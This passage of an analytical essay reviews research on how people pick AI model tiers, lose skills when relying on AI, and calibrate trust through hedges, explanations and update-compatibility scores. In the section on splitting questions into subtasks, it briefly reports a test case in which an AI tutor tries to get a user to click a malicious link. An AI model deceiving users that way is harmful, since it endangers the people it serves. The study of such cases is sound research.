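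Anthropic concludes that people match the model to the task. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if nobody ever switched models. Suppose half of subscribers always use Opus, half always use Sonnet, and both groups have the same number of conversations. If coding makes up 55% of the Opus group's conversations and 45% of the Sonnet group's, Opus will handle 55% of all coding and 45% of everything else. To show that people adapt their choice to the task, researchers would need to compare the same person's choices across tasks.

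Wages are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a well-paid lawyer may ask Claude to fix a typo. Anthropic notes that people may choose Sonnet for reasons unrelated to the task, such as saving their usage allowance. Students may be especially careful with theirs, which could partly explain the lower Opus share in education.

### Do defaults matter more than judgement?

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to select it themselves. Few did. OpenAI then launched GPT-5, which routed harder questions to a reasoning model automatically. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published figures a few days later, which Willison (2025) quotes:

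| Share using reasoning models each day | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month | 7% | 24% |

Daily use of the stronger model rose at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among Plus subscribers. People's needs cannot have changed that much in a few days, so many had been missing out on a model they could have used. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) also concludes that many people were not using AI fully.

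The figures are less extreme than they look, though, because they count people on a single day, and someone may need a reasoning model only occasionally. If each Plus subscriber who used one did so one day a week, 7% a day would add up to about half of all subscribers over a week. Some of the increase also probably came from curiosity rather than routing, since GPT-5 was new and heavily publicised. Higher use does not show that the router worked well either, since it may have sent some easy questions to a slower model.

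In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing free users' questions to reasoning models, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT free users to cheaper default AI model*. These users now have to press the Think button to use reasoning. If routing caused most of the earlier rise in their use of reasoning, that use should have fallen again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the effort slider in paid plans is unlikely to help much, because people largely ignored the old menu of models.

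Defaults can also change without users doing anything. In October 2026, OpenAI added the model GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. It warned in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that some subscribers might see Terra at medium effort in a default preset instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Anyone who relied on the preset could therefore get a different model, and people are poor at noticing such changes from the results alone.

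People had to switch from Sonnet to use Opus, so its high use is some evidence that defaults don't decide everything. But Anthropic counted conversations, whereas Altman counted people. If a fifth of subscribers always used Opus and had four times as many conversations each as everyone else, Opus would account for half of all use even if the other four fifths never switched models. Claude's users may also be more technical than ChatGPT's, since computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website and apps.

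People's choice of model seems to depend more on which product they use than on the value of their task. In data from spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but only 10% of conversations in ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. This 44-point gap is far larger than the differences between well-paid and badly paid work. It doesn't cleanly measure the effect of defaults, because part of it may come from free users, who are probably more common in chat, and part from programmers who deliberately choose the best model.

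How much people delegate to Claude also varies with the product they use. Someone writing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while a Claude Code session that produced one typically had a single human prompt. Overall, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, so the use of stronger models cannot explain most of it. But people who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code.

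The evidence as a whole suggests that defaults explain casual users' choice of tier better than judgement does, and this is certainly true for free users with only one model. Judgement has a visible but modest effect on the choices of heavy users who pay.

### What happens when students lose access?

Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested what students could do after an AI was taken away. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without AI or notes.

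Classes practised in one of three ways. Some had only their usual books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which was plain GPT-4 in a chat window. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but told it to offer hints without revealing the answer. GPT Tutor also gave the model the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

| Compared with students without AI | Grade on practice problems | Grade on the exam without AI |
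|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Plain GPT-4 (GPT Base) made students better at the practice problems but worse at solving similar problems alone. Adding tutoring features (GPT Tutor) largely removed this harm, though it did not make students better at maths than those who had practised without AI. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

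The experiment cannot show exactly why the add-on helped, because the add-on changed two things at once. GPT Tutor had the correct answers, and it withheld them from students. GPT Base solved only about half of the problems correctly, so its students may have learned less because they copied answers, because many of those answers were wrong, or both. Current models would solve far more of these problems, which would reduce the harm from wrong answers but might make copying more tempting.

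The results also show why the size of the drop after people lose access is a poor measure of harm. It has two parts:

drop when access ends = benefit of having the tool + skill lost or never gained

Suppose people who never use AI score 60 on a task. Users of one model score 70 with it and 55 after losing it, while users of a better model score 85 and then 60. The better model's users drop 25 points and the weaker model's users drop 15, but only the weaker model's users end up less skilled than people who never used AI. Losing a better tool nearly always lowers performance more, even if using it did no damage to skill. Researchers therefore need to compare users with people who never had the tool, as Bastani and colleagues did.

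### Do programmers learn less with AI?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among 52 mostly junior programmers. All knew Python but were new to Trio, a library that lets a program handle several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o during two tasks with Trio. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but with so few people its size is uncertain, with an implied 95% interval of about 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could be due to chance, so they learned less without a clear gain in speed.

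The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those using AI. Fixing more of their own mistakes may have helped the group without AI learn more. If so, a stronger model could reduce learning further by leaving fewer mistakes to fix.

The effect also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it wrote, averaged at least 65% on the quiz, while those who handed over the coding or debugging averaged less than 40%. But each pattern included only a few people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored well with any tool.

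Both experiments tested people soon after they first saw new material, so the results are evidence about failing to learn skills. They do not show whether an experienced programmer or mathematician would lose skills after a year of using AI, or whether the students and programmers in the experiments would have caught up later.

### Why did people miss GPT-4o?

People can also become unwilling to give up a particular model, and the one they are most attached to is not always the most capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Fast Company describes confusion and anger among people who had grown attached to the old models. GPT-5 did better on tests of reasoning and programming, but many users missed GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

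OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When it announced the decision, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That suggests strong attachment was rare, but the figure understates how common it was among people who had a choice, because free users could no longer select GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people.

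Something similar happened in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans called the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. GPT-6 had arrived in ChatGPT more than a month earlier, so many people still using GPT-5.6 had probably chosen to keep it. They are likely to be more attached to it than most users.

These reactions are good evidence that some people prefer an older model to a more capable one, but weaker evidence that they are emotionally attached to it. Some may have built prompts and routines around the old model, and others may have objected mainly to losing the choice. Some may have been right that the new model was worse for their purposes, since tests of reasoning do not measure whether a model is good company or writes in a style they like.

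### Would a better model make people more dependent?

None of these studies assigned people to different tiers and followed the same people for months, so they cannot show whether a higher tier creates more dependence. The experiments suggest ways it could. A stronger model can complete more of a task by itself, so people get less practice and have fewer errors to learn from. They may also check its work less. But a stronger model can also give better explanations and teach fewer mistakes.

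The school experiment shows that students can get more help without learning less. GPT Tutor improved practice grades far more than GPT Base did, but did no detectable harm to exam results. The model's capability may therefore matter less than whether the product gives people the answer or helps them find it. If so, a top-tier model that responds with questions and hints could leave students less dependent than a lower-tier one that writes out the solution.

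Usage data provide some evidence about longer periods, but only by comparing different people. In Anthropic's February data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it and less likely to hand over the whole task. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, or about 4 points after accounting for factors such as task, country and model. This does not look like people becoming steadily more passive. But early users may have been more skilled from the start, and the data exclude those who became dissatisfied and left.

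How long people keep a subscription is another possible sign of dependence. According to Illingworth, the average AI subscription in PNC's data was seven months long. Many subscriptions had not had time to last much longer, because the share of households paying had grown by about 155% in a year. At least 60% of those paying must therefore have started, or restarted, within that year. This makes the short average weak evidence that people find AI easy to give up.

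People's own reports are also of limited use. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026 and linked their answers to their usage. 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people report learning more. The students with GPT Base also didn't notice that they had learned less, even though they had taken an exam minutes earlier.

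## What helps people match their reliance to the model in front of them?

Many remedies that make people reject more wrong answers also make them reject more right ones. The more promising remedies give people a reason to reconsider a particular answer when they are likely to misjudge it. But a remedy that helps with a weak model can do harm with a strong one. None of the main experiments compared the same remedy across a company's model tiers.

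### A test for remedies

A remedy improves people's judgement if it lowers their acceptance of wrong answers by more than their acceptance of right ones. The sum of the overreliance rate (the share of wrong answers they accept) and the underreliance rate (the share of right answers they reject) measures this. It is 100% for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything, averages 100% for someone who flips a coin, and is zero for someone with perfect judgement.

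A lower combined rate does not guarantee more right answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a remedy cuts acceptance of wrong answers by *w* percentage points and of right answers by *r* points. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases,

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*

If an AI is right half the time, a remedy that cuts acceptance of its wrong answers by 20 percentage points and of its right answers by 5 raises accuracy by 7.5 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same remedy lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. To raise accuracy with the 90% model, a remedy must reduce acceptance of wrong answers by more than nine times as many points as it reduces acceptance of right ones.

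Results so far are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured both kinds of error or something similar. A remedy improved people's reliance in seven of them, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The counts don't reflect how large the effects or the experiments were.

### Do general warnings work?

A simple remedy is a reminder to check the answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this reminder with two more elaborate aids. In the study, 400 people answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, read good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the reminder, some saw GPT-4o's most uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance that did not give the answer.

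The aids reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the reminder made people better at telling when to follow the advice, and only on the law-test questions. Guidance without an answer helped people stick to their own judgement when it was better, but they took significantly longer. Participants gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after rightly doing so, so confidence was a poor sign of whether an aid had worked.

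Highlighting had the least effect of the three. It worked better in Spatharioti and colleagues' vehicle task, where people who asked again usually got the right figure. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), highlighting likely translation errors encouraged overreliance, perhaps because people assumed the unmarked text was safe to rely on. A transcript of the original speech helped people learn when the translation tended to fail. Like a good citation, it gave them something to check the output against. However, people with only basic knowledge of the language struggled to improve.

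Asking the model again is not a dependable way to check its answer. In a think-aloud study of 16 ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues found that follow-up questions did not make people more accurate, though the group was too small to rule out a benefit. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008, then changed the year to 2006.

### Matching the support to the user's trust

A warning shown to everyone also reaches people who already trust the AI too little. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to avoid this by matching the support to each person's latest trust rating, given after they learned the right answer to each question. If the rating was below 5 out of 10, the assistant gave reasons for its next answer. If it was above 8, the assistant gave a counter-explanation, which restated its answer but added reasons it might be wrong.

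In experiments with simulated assistants, showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. The combined rate of underreliance and overreliance also fell, by 9% to 38%, so people did not simply start accepting everything. Showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and the combined rate by 19% to 36%. In at least one task, people must therefore also have rejected fewer right answers, which is surprising for a warning. The counter-explanations often gave reasons in favour of the answer too, so they may have helped people weigh both sides.

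Showing the explanations all the time worked less well. In the medical task, constant supporting explanations even made doctors' decisions less accurate.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays without explanations. A forced 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high and improved both accuracy and the combined rate. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. The message was untrue, since the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

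A later experiment tested the two kinds of explanation with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The table covers questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Same support for everyone | Support matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Combined rate when trust was low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |
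| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are large, but Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for them. The comparison also leaves out moments of middling trust. Explanations can change how much people trust the assistant later, so the two groups' moments of low or high trust may have involved different kinds of people or questions.

This method would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot because users rarely learn the right answer immediately, and few would rate their trust after every reply. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier questions, but their best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.5.

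The thresholds also suit a fairly weak assistant. The simulated assistants were right 71% and 64% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 was probably too high. That rating could be reasonable for a model that is right 95% of the time. A product that kept the old threshold would then raise doubts about nearly every answer, even though almost all of the answers would be correct.

### What if the model says "I'm not sure"?

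A model can also express doubt in its answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of doing so with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. People could use any source they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another group, the hedges used general wording such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

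| | People's accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% | – |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with general hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with no hedges, while general hedges did not. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two types directly, the only significant difference was that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system, so the results don't prove that first-person wording leads to better decisions than general wording. People's comments suggest why the two might differ. Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limits (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw general hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

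In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| Wording | Right answers accepted, without and with a hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% and 89.2% | 56.4% and 48.0% |
| General | 94.8% and 83.1% | 67.2% and 52.0% |

First-person and general hedges both reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, but general hedges led people to reject many more right answers. At these rates, first-person hedges placed at random raise users' accuracy only if the model is right less than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold is about 57%. For first-person hedges to help users of a model that is right 90% of the time, the model would have to be at least three times as likely to hedge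 a wrong answer as a right one. Hedging by a strong model is therefore unlikely to help unless the model has some ability to tell when it is wrong.

This calculation may understate the benefit. The first-person group also resisted unhedged wrong answers better than people who never saw a hedge, perhaps because seeing occasional hedges made them more careful. They showed no loss of accuracy when the AI was right. But even with hedges, wrong answers misled them about half the time, and they did no better overall than people without AI.

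### Two possible answers, or smaller subtasks?

When a model has low confidence, it could also show its two best answers, or split the question into parts and send the hardest ones to people. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. In the second method, the model divided each question into about nine subtasks, sent a fifth of them to people, and combined the results into a final answer.

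| | People alone | Shown the two best answers | Given subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the model was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Showing two answers helped mainly where the model was right, and only that gain, of 17.4 points, was statistically significant. These figures are weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the model's answers led to overreliance. Accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether the gains in the two cases differed. Their published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference.

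Their data on what people chose are more convincing. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, and in 29% of the cases where they rejected the suggestions. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. The study had no group that saw only one answer, so we can't tell whether two answers lead to less overreliance than one.

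Subtasks made no significant difference, whether the model was right or wrong. They seemed to help with factual questions that people could look up one step at a time, where majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On expert-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, though there were only 12 such questions.

Splitting the task into subtasks failed on all 17 questions about deceptive AI behaviour. People can't correct a mistake if the model leaves out the question that would reveal it. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

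### Would it help to show the model's name and accuracy?

Users can adjust to a model only if they know which one they are using. ChatGPT's menu mostly shows effort levels, and some products switch models automatically. Companies publish accuracy figures when they launch a model, but these are averages over test questions and may be a poor guide to how well the model does a particular user's task. In interviews for *From keywords to semantics* (2025), people who search for datasets wanted to know a model's version, release date and limitations, and who was responsible for it.

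No published experiment appears to test whether showing people a language model's true name, tier or accuracy on the task helps them reject its wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Yin and colleagues showed that stating a model's accuracy changes how often people follow it, but did not show that people follow it more selectively. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) found that the effect of disclosing an AI's advanced abilities on trust depended on expertise. But the "users" seem to have been simulated personas, so the result is weak evidence about people.

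Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, came closer with a chart of the AI's and the user's past performance. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six aids. Before getting an aid, they changed 46% of their right answers to wrong ones when the AI was wrong, and corrected only 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They were no better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

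The chart made people engage more with the suggestions, but its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.092), although the paper's abstract lists it among the aids that significantly improved performance. Only 18 people used the chart, so it may still help. Any gain could also have come from having a third try at the question.

People can use a single accuracy figure to judge how much to trust a model overall, but not to decide which of its answers to doubt. Separate figures for each kind of task could help with that. Ergo, for example, failed 25.8% of the tasks in one coding test and 78.7% of those in a science test. Someone with equal numbers of both kinds and time to check half of Ergo's work would cover about half of the failures by checking at random, but about 75% by checking only the science tasks. The same figures could mislead people whose own tasks differ from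 the tests, and a famous model name could influence people's impressions even after they have used the model.

### What should buyers measure?

A company that chooses between models by asking its staff which one they prefer may pick the one that leads to worse decisions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 9 points but made them less inclined to use the system.

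Blind ratings are better because people do not know which model they are using, so its name and price cannot influence them. These ratings can also reveal differences that individuals miss, as the face recognition experiment showed. But they still measure impressions, and people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. Where correctness matters, buyers also need to check the outcome.

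To measure how well staff match their reliance to the model, a company could give them real tasks with known answers, assign the models at random, and have someone grade the finished work without knowing which model was used. Some of the tasks should include known errors in the model's output. The company could then count how many errors staff catch and how many right answers they change to wrong ones, and use those counts to judge whether a warning or other aid is worth adding.

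Such a trial needs to be fairly large. If finished work contains an error 15% of the time with one model and 8% with the other, the company would need about 325 tasks per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Smaller trials can still reveal big problems, but finding no difference in 30 tasks would be nearly meaningless.

### What happens after an upgrade?

Even a well-tested remedy may work less well when the company replaces the model. A list of the model's weak spots can become outdated, and a warning that suited the old version may appear too often or in the wrong places.

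*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how people cope with such a change. In an online game, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. People couldn't tell this from what they saw, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the right answer by another method, which earned nothing.

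Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. People earned more if the new version made no new kinds of error. If it did make new ones, they earned less than people whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Someone who knows exactly where the old version fails earns 3.2 cents per round on average. If all of the new version's errors are in places where the old one was reliable, and the person does not adapt, their average earnings fall to 0.2 cents, even though Marvin has become more accurate. They gain nothing from the errors that the update fixed, because they already avoided relying on Marvin in those places.

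The experiment shows that an upgrade can make results worse, at least for a while. But Marvin's errors were unusually easy to learn because the game had simple rules and gave feedback after every round. Users of language models have a much vaguer idea of where their model fails, so they lose less when an upgrade makes that knowledge outdated. Upgrades are most likely to cause trouble for experienced users who do the same kind of task every day and have stopped checking the parts that always went well.

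Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = answers that both versions get right ÷ answers that the old version gets right

Suppose an upgrade raises accuracy from 85% to 92%. If all of the new version's errors are on tasks the old one handled correctly, it fails on about 9% of those tasks, so compatibility is about 91%. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple prediction programs on more data, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. They could raise it by penalising new errors during training, and the first gains reduced accuracy only slightly.

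Telling people about an update may help, but a bare notice is not always enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which a simple notice helped repair trust after failures. Repairing trust is useful only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people may adapt more slowly if they don't understand what has changed. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), changes around a model, such as a redesigned interface or different human oversight, can cause similar problems.

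Before staff start using a new version of a model, a company can test it on a saved set of past tasks. The most useful notice to staff would then list the kinds of task that the old version did well and the new one fails, since staff could not tell from a higher average score where to start checking again.
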